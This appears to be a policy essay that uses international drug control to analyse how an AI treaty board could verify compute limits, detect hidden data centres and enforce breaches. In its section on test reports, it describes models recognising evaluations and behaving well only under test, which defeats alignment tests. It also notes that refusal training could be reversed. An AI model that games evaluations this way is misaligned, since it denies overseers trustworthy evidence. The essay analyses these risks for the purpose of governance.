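After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and named reasoning models, which developers train largely with reinforcement learning, as the cause.

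Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a board could count it. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pretraining, and the total does not show which. The wording of the rule also matters. Suppose a rule forbids any single "training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer could pretrain a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later use another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither run would break the rule, although the model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 in total. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by counting the cumulative compute used to train a model, and an AI agreement should do the same.

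A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the effect with hypothetical numbers, in which a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. None of the threshold regimes that Ansari surveys attaches any duty to this kind of computing. Barnett gives a partial answer, arguing that if making a model dangerous in this way takes a great deal of computing, it may be possible only on large clusters that are already monitored. But to an AI board that has only paper accounts, the work would look like ordinary requests from users.

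Finally, a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. Take a large model with a trillion weights that needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Producing one token takes it about two operations per weight, so it can write a trillion tokens of training text for 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 50 billion weights on that text takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

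The project uses 2.3 × 10^24 operations in all, less than 1 per cent of what the large model needed and well below the European and American thresholds. The small model would probably be worse than the large one at many things, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models can give comparable capabilities with much less compute. Somebody still has to train the large model first, and the training rule would apply to that run. Once that run is approved and other developers can buy access to the model, they can copy part of its ability in runs that need no approval.

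### Other things to count

Pachocki proposes measuring loss itself. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better methods and data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's response, adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

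Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. That is fairly easy to correct, but deliberate manipulation is not. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is highly capable but never uses the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, which a board that receives only government returns could not do.

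Scores that measure capability directly have no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Epoch AI's capability index to IQ, where the gap in ability between 115 and 130 need not equal the gap between 85 and 100. States could agree to report such scores, but nobody could add or balance them as the Board does with kilograms.

### Public release and internal use

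For the deployment rule, an AI board would need evidence about particular models. Public release is easy to see because companies advertise it, and the board could compare the launch date with the date of the test report. The board would find it harder to confirm that the public is using the model the testers examined. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with one recorded at the test. If the developer only sells access, the proof has to come from inside its data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tests and the service in secure areas of the chips, which could prove that the weights are the same, but they warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

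A developer's internal use of its models is not visible in this way. It may matter more than release, because a model that helps researchers build its successor can speed up AI development before any customer has seen it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two possible limits on this use, neither of which the specimen deployment rule covers. Under a lag, a company may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old for AI research. Under a freeze, it may not use models above a certain level of capability for that work.

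A board would have difficulty checking either limit. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that verifying a delay on internal use requires audited accounts of how the company uses all its compute, because it could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example disclosure in which 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers. A government could pass such figures to an AI board, but the board would have to trust the auditor to have separated research from customer service correctly.

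### Test reports as evidence

A government could send the board the developer's test reports, statements from outside auditors, and incident reports. The test reports are the most detailed, but the developer usually writes them. An outside reviewer provides a second account, somewhat like the exporting country's record of a drug shipment. For example, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewed Anthropic's risk report on possible sabotage. But unlike an exporting government, which keeps its records whether or not the importer likes it, a voluntary reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show. The board should give more weight to a statement from an auditor who is appointed by law and whom the company cannot dismiss.

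Incident reports describe what happened in real use, but only after the event. A lack of reports may just mean that nobody checks, as in the example of South.

Even an honest test report may mislead if the model recognised the test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The researchers found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting models to become even more aware of being evaluated.

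A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models would behave dangerously in use, that a test catches 90 per cent of those when they do not recognise it, and that safe models always pass. Then only about 1.1 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80 per cent of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test catches only 18 per cent of them, and the share of dangerous models among those that pass is

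(0.10 × 0.82) / (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 8.4 per cent.

The test has barely improved on the 10 per cent the board would have assumed without it. These percentages are invented, but the board would need real ones to judge how much evidence a pass provides.

Capability tests are probably more trustworthy than alignment tests, since a model that does a difficult task has shown that it can. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An AI board could verify that a state had required the agreed tests and that the model had passed them, but it could not infer from a pass, especially on alignment tests, that the model was safe to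 release.

### How drug control updates its lists

Drug control also has to keep up with change, because chemists keep inventing drugs that the treaties do not list. Under the 1961 convention, a government or the WHO can propose listing a new substance. WHO experts assess how addictive and harmful it is and recommend what to do. The 53 member states of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then decide by simple majority. The decision binds every party without a new treaty or ratification, though many countries still have to update their own laws. For precursors, the Board does the assessment instead of the WHO, and the Commission needs a two-thirds majority.

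States could revise an AI threshold in the same way, with a technical panel in place of the WHO. The legal design is sound, but the drug system is slow compared with AI development. Carfentanil, an opioid far stronger than fentanyl, was killing people in Ohio in summer 2016. WHO experts reviewed it in November 2017, and the Commission listed it in March 2018, about 20 months after the first wave of deaths. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, a threshold would become about six times too lenient in that time. Votes can also be political. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the 1961 convention's strictest schedule, but the Commission did not agree until December 2020, when it voted 27 to 25. The Commission can impose provisional controls on a new drug while the WHO deliberates, and an AI agreement should probably include a similar power.

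Europe's experience suggests that a quick procedure for changing a threshold is not enough to keep it current. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, which is still 10^25, without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023 and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had asked it to.

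A panel would also have to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to cross the European threshold. An agreement meant to cover only the frontier should raise its threshold to exclude models that have become ordinary, while one meant to prevent a fixed level of danger should lower it as training becomes more efficient. A WHO panel can at least identify the molecule it is reviewing, but an AI panel would start from estimates of efficiency gains that range from 2 to 400 times a year. The agreement could set a default, such as cutting the threshold to a third every year unless the members vote otherwise, so that a deadlock does not leave an outdated threshold in place.

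### When a crude limit is worth having

There is a serious case for a crude limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests cannot cover every risk from an advanced model, whereas a compute threshold is objective and lets governments intervene early, provided regulators can revise it quickly. An approximate rule may well do more good than a precise one if rival governments can check only the approximate one. Larsen and colleagues similarly support a limit on loss despite its flaws, because it would create a standard that others could improve.

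This defence depends on what the limit is for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using compute to pick out models that need closer scrutiny, and Ansari also considers it useful for a first screening. A run above the threshold would then lead to tests and questions, but staying below it would not certify a model as safe. For screening, it is enough that most worrying models need more compute than the threshold, which seems likely as long as developers keep making their largest runs larger. A treaty that relied on the threshold alone to prevent dangerous models would need almost all of them to be above it, and distillation and reinforcement learning make that hard to guarantee.

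A limit on compute also leaves developers with progress they have made but cannot yet use. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a two-year cap holds back a ninefold gain, which a state that left the agreement could use at once. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless catching up later does more harm than the extra time does good. That is reasonable if governments use the time to improve their tests and safeguards.

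The drafters can allow for drift by setting the threshold lower than they otherwise would. If the yearly gain is threefold and the threshold is revised every year, it would be at most three times too lenient just before each revision, which a safety margin could cover. With a tenfold yearly gain and no revision for three years, the threshold would become a thousand times too lenient. The board could then report full compliance even though the limit no longer prevented dangerous AI development.

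## Detecting activity that no state has declared

A government could accurately report every chip in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model in one it had not declared. The fourth premise is that undeclared activity leaves traces, and that the AI board may use them. The narcotics board faces the same problem on a huge scale, since the people who make heroin and illegal fentanyl operate without licences.

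### Illegal drugs and the Board's sources

A government's annual return includes two items on the illegal drug trade: the drugs its officers have seized and, as far as it can be determined, the area planted with opium poppy. Both depend on what the state has managed to find. If a country reports seizing two tonnes of heroin, the Board cannot tell from the return whether this reflects effective policing or a very large heroin trade.

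Better evidence on opium comes from outside the states' returns. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates the Afghan crop largely from satellite images, so it does not have to rely on the Taliban's own figures. It found that the area under poppy fell from 233,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,800 in 2023, after the Taliban banned cultivation. This method works because poppies stand in open fields for months. Satellite surveys cannot count fentanyl laboratories, and INCB observes in its report for 2025 that synthetic drugs are easier to make and conceal than plant-based ones.

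For synthetic drugs, the Board mostly learns what police and customs officers share with it. Its IONICS system, through which governments exchange reports of trafficking in new drugs, processed nearly 25,000 incidents in 2024, according to INCB. Governments also used the Board's online system for announcing shipments to stop enough fentanyl precursor to make up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, according to *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026). Both systems are valuable to the police, but they start from an incident an officer has noticed or a shipment a trader has announced.

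The 1961 convention also limits what information the Board can use to open a formal inquiry. Under Article 14, the information may come from governments, UN organs and specialised agencies. Other intergovernmental bodies, and international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with UN consultative status, qualify as sources only if the Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves them on the Board's recommendation. The Board could not open an inquiry based on a newspaper investigation, a commercial satellite image or a letter from a factory chemist unless one of these sources adopted it first. A government could do so, and the article does not limit governments to reporting on themselves.

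The Board then needs "objective reasons to believe" that a state is seriously endangering the convention's aims by failing to carry it out. If no state has failed in its duties but a country is becoming an important centre of illegal production, the Board can still propose consultations. In both cases it must keep the exchange confidential unless it decides to bring the matter to the other parties.

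The Board has been more closed than its treaties require. The International Harm Reduction Association's *Unique in International Relations* (2008) compares it with the UN committees that monitor human rights treaties. Those committees invite NGOs to submit "alternative reports", use the reports to draw up questions for the government, and let the NGOs observe the meeting where it answers. The Board met in private and published no minutes. It has since opened up a little, and in May 2024 it consulted civil society groups about synthetic drugs.

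An AI board with no power to inspect could copy the human rights committees. A research group such as Epoch AI could submit a report on a building that looked like an undeclared data centre. The government would then have to answer questions about that particular building in front of the people who had studied it, though it might lie.

The convention has one provision, Article 21 bis, that makes illegal production count against a state. If significant amounts of opium from a country with a legal crop reach traffickers, the Board may deduct some or all of that amount from the country's next opium estimate, even if the farmers grew it illegally. This gives a legal producer a reason to police its own opium farming. It does not affect a country that has no legal opium crop, because the Board has no estimate to cut.

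### Visits by consent

Members of the Board visit countries on missions arranged "in agreement with the Governments concerned", according to Devex's short profile, *International Narcotics Control Board*. The Board says these missions are meant to assess needs and recommend improvements. Its visitors have no right to arrive unannounced, search a warehouse or take samples. In 2024 the Board carried out no country missions because the UN was short of cash.

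A visit of this kind can show whether a health ministry has enough pharmacists and whether its officials understand the forms they send to Vienna. That is useful evidence on the first premise, that states apply their laws. It reveals little about whether a state's declarations are complete, because a government will not show visitors what it is hiding. An AI board that toured three declared data centres by invitation would likewise learn more about the national regulator than about any undeclared site.

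### Drugs for "special purposes"

Some legal drugs are also outside the Board's scrutiny. Article 1 of the convention defines special stocks as drugs that a government holds "for special government purposes and to meet exceptional circumstances". INCB says in its training material that these stocks are for military purposes as well as exceptional circumstances. The definition could also cover a reserve for earthquakes, and the government decides what to put in these stocks.

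Three provisions limit the Board's scrutiny of these drugs. Article 12(4) prevents it from requiring a government to explain its estimate for special purposes, Article 13(4) bars it from questioning the statistics, and Article 20(3) excuses governments from reporting how much they hold in special stocks. A government must still include planned additions to those stocks in its estimate, and it must report what it acquires for special purposes and what it releases to civilians. The acquisitions also count towards the national ceiling on manufacture and imports.

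The Board can therefore calculate an upper limit on the hidden quantity. If a state acquires 40 kg of morphine a year for special purposes over ten years and releases 100 kg to civilian hospitals, it has added at most 300 kg to its special stocks. The Board cannot find out whether the 300 kg is still in an army depot, went to wounded soldiers or was stolen.

This is a tolerable gap for morphine, because armies need limited amounts and use them up. The same exemption would do far more damage to an AI agreement. Suppose a defence ministry reports that it has acquired 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about

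100,000 × (3.15 × 10^7) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

in a year. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 operations, and the AI board could not ask about any of them. A broad exemption for "state purposes" would be worse still, since a government could hire a private developer and declare the whole project exempt.

Nuclear safeguards allow a narrower exception. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, promise not to use the material in explosives, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity. No state had used this exception by 2025. If states insisted on a military exemption in an AI agreement, they could at least apply the training rule to military developers and exempt only the details of their work. The board should also state in its findings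 how many chips it could not ask about.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, IAEA inspectors checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all of it there. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and in 1991 they uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium that had employed several thousand people and run for most of a decade. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors had been visiting.

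Iraq's declaration had been correct but very incomplete. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but routine inspections took place at agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it had grounds for one, but it had no regular way to find such grounds because it looked mainly at what states had declared.

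The discovery depended on outside information as well as access. An Iraqi defector described the enrichment work, and American satellites photographed suspicious equipment. In June 1991 inspectors followed a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had also planned a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared fuel, but Allied bombing stopped the plan. A declaration that is correct at one inspection can therefore become false before the next.

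The IAEA's governors responded first by affirming, in 1992, the agency's right to additional information and to special inspections. The agency soon tried to use these rights in North Korea, where inspectors' samples contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the United States showed the governors satellite images of two places that seemed to hold undeclared waste. The IAEA demanded access, but North Korea refused, so the inspectors knew from outside information where to look but could not get in.

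In 1997 the governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states may add to their existing one. It changed two things:

- **Information.** A state must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.
- **Access.** Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

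The IAEA combines these declarations with trade data, scientific papers, commercial satellite images and information from other governments. If it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. In recent years it has reached this conclusion for only a little over half of the states with the protocol in force, which suggests how much work it takes to confirm that a state's declarations are complete, even with inspectors.

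An AI board could adopt the longer declaration without the access. States could report their imports of large cooling equipment, new high-voltage connections and contracts for data-centre construction, which the board could compare with the number of chips declared. However, a finished training run leaves no residue in the building like the particles of enriched uranium that a cotton swab can pick up years later. An inspector who arrived after the run would have to rely on logs, which the developer could have altered, or on finding the weights.

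### What a hidden data centre gives away

How easily a hidden data centre can be detected depends on its size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well signals such as cooling equipment, electricity use and staff talking would reveal facilities of decreasing size. They measure size in H100-equivalents and assume each draws about one kilowatt, slightly less than Epoch AI assumes, so a facility with 10,000 of them draws roughly 10 megawatts.

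| Signal | Size it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling plant in satellite images | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings |
| The same features seen from aircraft | About the same | The state can close its airspace |
| Electricity records | About 10,000 | The records belong to utilities, and other industries also draw steady power |
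| Chip production and sales records | No fixed minimum | They can show that chips are missing but not where they are |
| Staff and whistleblowers | No published minimum | Fewer people know about a small site |
| National intelligence | Unknown to the public | Other states may be unable to check it |

The figure for satellites depends on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres but usually has large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with many of them stands out. At a tenth of that computing capacity, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use. At a hundredth, the facility could fit inside a 12-metre container.

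The empirical support is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares visible construction with the dates companies had announced, in two case studies, and describes satellite images as one complementary layer of verification. That seems about right, because checking on a building whose owner has announced it is much easier than finding one that nobody has mentioned.

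Monitoring electricity use has similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, though Pilz and Heim think this is probably too low. A modest staff could examine that many. But the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts at a steady rate, as a training run might. A data centre that draws 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of ordinary business customers.

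Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting the largest sites. Commercial satellite images show the power lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, they note, and these use about as much electricity as large data centres. They think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried transmission lines. They add that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. An AI board could ask for this data in the annual return, but each state would choose which meters to include and could leave out those at an undeclared site.

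At 16-bit speeds, about 7,900 H100s can reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in a year, and about 800 can reach the European threshold of 10^25. Given these size limits, satellites might barely be able to detect a single site large enough to reach the American threshold, if nobody had tried to hide it, but they would probably miss one that could reach only the European threshold.

Detection is harder when a state tries to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Distributed training also makes detection harder, because several smaller sites can work on one model. As training gets cheaper, smaller sites matter more each year.

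Some proposed agreements set limits far below what these signals could detect. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters of about 16 H100s. About 80 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in a year. No outside observer could search the world for clusters that small, so such an agreement would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips had gone after leaving the factory.

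### Following the chips and the people

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and a chip that never enters a declared site leaves a gap in the records, whatever the size of the building that houses it. Scher and colleagues add that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

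Present records would leave room for a lot of undeclared activity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. Those chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts, so they would be very hard to hide all in one place, but 1 per cent of them would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

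If states reliably tracked every new chip from the factory, the board would mostly be searching for hidden chips made before the agreement. The supply of those chips could not grow. They would also break down and fall behind newer ones, though better training methods could offset some of that loss.

Tracking chips does not rule out an undeclared run in a declared building, and satellites cannot detect one. The people working on the run may be the best source of information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence to spot unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also proposes research into lie detection and sting operations to catch people willing to join a covert project. Sting operations are work for a police force or an intelligence agency, and a board of thirteen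 part-time experts in Vienna probably could not run them.

The number of people who know makes a large difference. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent.

With 10 people it falls to 18 per cent. These figures may well be too optimistic for a dictatorship, where the people on a secret project are carefully chosen and afraid of the consequences. Several thousand people worked on Iraq's enrichment programme, yet inspectors did not detect it for years.

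### The technical proposals

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers. Three use technology. Security features inside a chip could record what it did, devices called network taps could examine the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity, such as power use, for comparison with the declared work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeated the network taps could still be exposed by one of its engineers.

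Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offer a longer list of mechanisms. One is a limit on the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but a very slow link to anything outside. The outside link would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to exchange the updates that a large training run needs. Another mechanism is a secure processor beside each AI chip that could check the chip's memory against the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that most of the mechanisms on their list needed years of research.

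The list also includes AI systems that carry out checks for both sides, so that neither has to show the other its secrets, and AI models trained to refuse work that would break an international agreement. The second idea is attractive if AI does much of the research on new models. But the board would need evidence that the refusals were reliable, and training a model to stop refusing might be as easy as training it to refuse.

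The proposals differ most in whose cooperation they require.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Entry to the data centre | Usable now |
| Network taps | Devices on site | Largely untested |
| Power sensors and re-running of declared work | Devices on site and a data centre that both sides trust | Unsolved technical problems |
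| Security features in chips | New or modified chips | Simple versions are common, but a state might defeat them |
| Limits on connections between chips | Changes on site and continued monitoring | Small changes to existing technology |
| Sales, electricity and permit records | National law | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Legal protection and access to staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |
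| Satellite images | No consent | In use |
| National intelligence | No consent | In use, but hard for others to verify |

An AI board with the narcotics board's powers could not use the first five by itself. A national regulator could install the devices and pass on the readings. These would be good evidence against a developer deceiving its own government, but weak evidence against a government that took part in the deception, because that government would control the devices. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to circumvent both kinds of hardware, inside chips and outside them, until research progresses substantially.

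The records in the next two rows suit such a board better, but they too pass through the state. A whistleblower law helps an engineer report a company to the government, but it does little for an engineer who wants to report the government itself, unless the board can receive the message directly and the engineer can leave the country. Only satellite images and intelligence avoid the state entirely. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers.

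Researchers have concentrated on watching known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only five include protection for whistleblowers. They argue that as the compute threshold falls, searching for hidden capacity becomes impractical sooner than the other parts of verification. MIRI answers the objection that states would run covert projects by pointing to the combined measures in its proposed agreement, including supplier audits, inspections and checks on how chips are used. That is a reasonable defence of MIRI's agreement, but a board that has only reports could not rely on those measures.

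### Completeness with and without outside information

A board that could use only each state's reports about itself would have almost no way to tell whether those reports were complete. If exporters' reports counted as evidence, it could notice that a state had imported more chips than it declared in data centres. That comparison would not reveal chips made and used in one country, or an undeclared run at a declared site. The board could then accurately say only that it had found no inconsistency in what the state reported.

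Some invented numbers show how little that finding is worth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a hidden site with 20,000 chips, and that a check of its reports would reveal such a site 5 per cent of the time. If the board finds nothing, the chance of a hidden site falls only to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers together raised the board's chance of finding the site to 70 per cent, a clean result would lower the chance that the site existed to about 3.2 per cent. For a site with 1,000 chips, this outside information might raise the chance of detection only to 15 per cent, and a clean result would leave an 8.6 per cent chance that the site existed. Outside information would therefore help much more with large sites than with small ones.

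The board would need analysts who can judge intelligence from states, as well as permission to use it. States that supply intelligence have their own interests, and some of what they supply is wrong. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents it had received from the United States, which described an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, were forgeries. An AI board without its own analysts would have to either believe such an accusation or ignore it.

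The board would also often be unable to determine from a distance whether a suspicion was correct. In April 2008 the United States gave the IAEA evidence that a Syrian building, which Israel had bombed the previous September, had been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008, and inspectors found uranium particles. It then refused further access to the site. The IAEA took until May 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor. An AI training run would be over long before the board finished an inquiry of that length.

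The list of permitted sources is nevertheless one of the easiest parts of an AI agreement to improve. The drafters could let the board act on commercial satellite images, published research, company records and messages from individuals without giving it the right to enter any building. The board could then detect undeclared data centres fairly reliably if they held more than about 10,000 chips and nobody had worked hard to conceal them. It would still fail to detect small clusters and secret work on declared chips, and a broad military exemption would prevent it from asking about even some very large sites.

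## What happens after a breach is found

An AI board that found a breach would have to persuade someone else to act on it. The argument's last premise is that a published finding changes what states do. The narcotics board has been able to test this premise since 1968, because Article 14 of the 1961 convention lists what the board may do when a state fails to carry out the treaty.

### The steps of Article 14

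| Step | What the Board may do | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Propose confidential talks or ask for an explanation | Decline the talks, though it must explain an alleged failure |
| Remedial measures | Call on the government to correct the failure | Refuse, and risk a referral |
| Study | Propose a study inside the country | Refuse, or choose the methods and approve the experts |
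| Referral | Report the matter to the other parties, the Economic and Social Council and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Attend the Board's meeting and have its own views published |
| Embargo | Recommend that other states stop drug exports to the country, imports from it, or both | Bring the matter before the Council |

Every decision under the article needs the votes of two thirds of the whole Board (nine of the 13 members), so five members can block any step. The Board may skip the call for remedial measures if it expects a refusal.

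That call is the only point in the convention at which the Board may recommend remedies to a government without its consent, according to *The Spectre of Article 14* (2023), an analysis by the drug-policy research groups IDPC and GDPO. The Board can leave the remedy vague or ask for a change in national law. In a modest example from the UN's official commentary, a country has licensed so many manufacturers or importers that drugs leak into the illicit trade, and the Board proposes fewer licences. An AI board might similarly ask a government to stop its regulator from approving training runs without reading the applications.

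Referral makes the dispute public, and the Council may pass it on to the UN General Assembly. Adolf Lande, a UN official closely involved in drafting the convention, wrote in 1972 that publicity was the Board's main weapon and influenced governments more than an embargo would.

States do not have to follow an embargo the Board recommends, although a 1953 protocol had allowed the Board's predecessor to impose a binding one on opium. The United States tried to restore that power in 1972. The Soviet Union was among the states that objected, arguing that only the UN Security Council could impose sanctions on a government.

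### Countries that have faced the procedure

Because the early steps are confidential, there is little public record of how well they work. IDPC-GDPO cite a 2012 estimate that the Board had threatened action about five times, and each time the government apparently changed course before the case went further. Herbert Schaepe, the Board's secretary from 1991 to 2004, said that the country concerned had not wanted to be named before the Council as a treaty breaker. An official of the Board's predecessor gave the 1961 conference a similar account of three cases from before the Second World War. These accounts are plausible, but they come from the institution's own officials, and nobody outside can check what the governments had done or how much they changed.

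Afghanistan is the only country whose case has become public. The Board invoked Article 14 over Afghan opium in 2000. After the Taliban banned poppy growing, the area under poppy fell from about 82,000 hectares in 2000 to about 8,000 in 2001. It then rose under the next government to a record 328,000 hectares in 2017. After some 16 years the case became mainly a request for help. By March 2019 the Board had invoked Article 14 bis, with the Afghan government's agreement, to call on UN bodies to give the country more assistance (UN Information Service, 2019).

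Afghan opium cultivation collapsed again after the Taliban's second ban, in 2022. Dawn's *Opium cultivation down 20pc in Afghanistan, UN says* (2025) reports a further fall, and that several people died in May 2024 when farmers clashed with forces sent to destroy their poppies. The *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) attributes the 2025 drop in production to enforcement of the ban and to drought. The Board's pressure can't explain much of this history, because that pressure continued through both the boom and the second collapse. It may have had some influence on the first ban, but the Taliban were also seeking diplomatic recognition at the time.

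Australia gives better evidence that a threat can work temporarily. In the late 1990s it was considering rooms where people could inject drugs under supervision. The Board's secretariat indicated that the country might eventually face an embargo on its opiate exports, which mattered because Tasmania grows a lucrative legal poppy crop. IDPC-GDPO conclude that this delayed the plan. Sydney still opened its first supervised injecting centre in 2001, and the poppy trade survived.

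### Why the Board has held back over cannabis

As of January 2023, the Board had never recommended an embargo on any country. There is no sign that it has done so since, and a recommendation would be hard to keep secret because it has to go to the treaty's parties.

Legal cannabis is the obvious candidate for proceedings under Article 14. In September 2022 the Board's president, Jagjit Pavadia, told the Commission that legalising drugs for non-medical purposes gravely undermined the consensus behind the conventions, and drew its attention to that article. She did not name a country. IDPC-GDPO think the Board may already have opened confidential proceedings against Canada or others, though they have no direct evidence.

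An embargo would be a poor tool for this dispute. Stopping exports to a country could deprive patients of medicine, which would look especially bad for the Board because it complains every year about untreated pain. An export ban would also have little effect on a country that made its own medicines, as Canada may be able to. Stopping imports from Canada would hurt its drug companies, but voters there would probably punish a government that repealed a popular law on the Board's orders. Singling out one country also becomes harder as more countries legalise.

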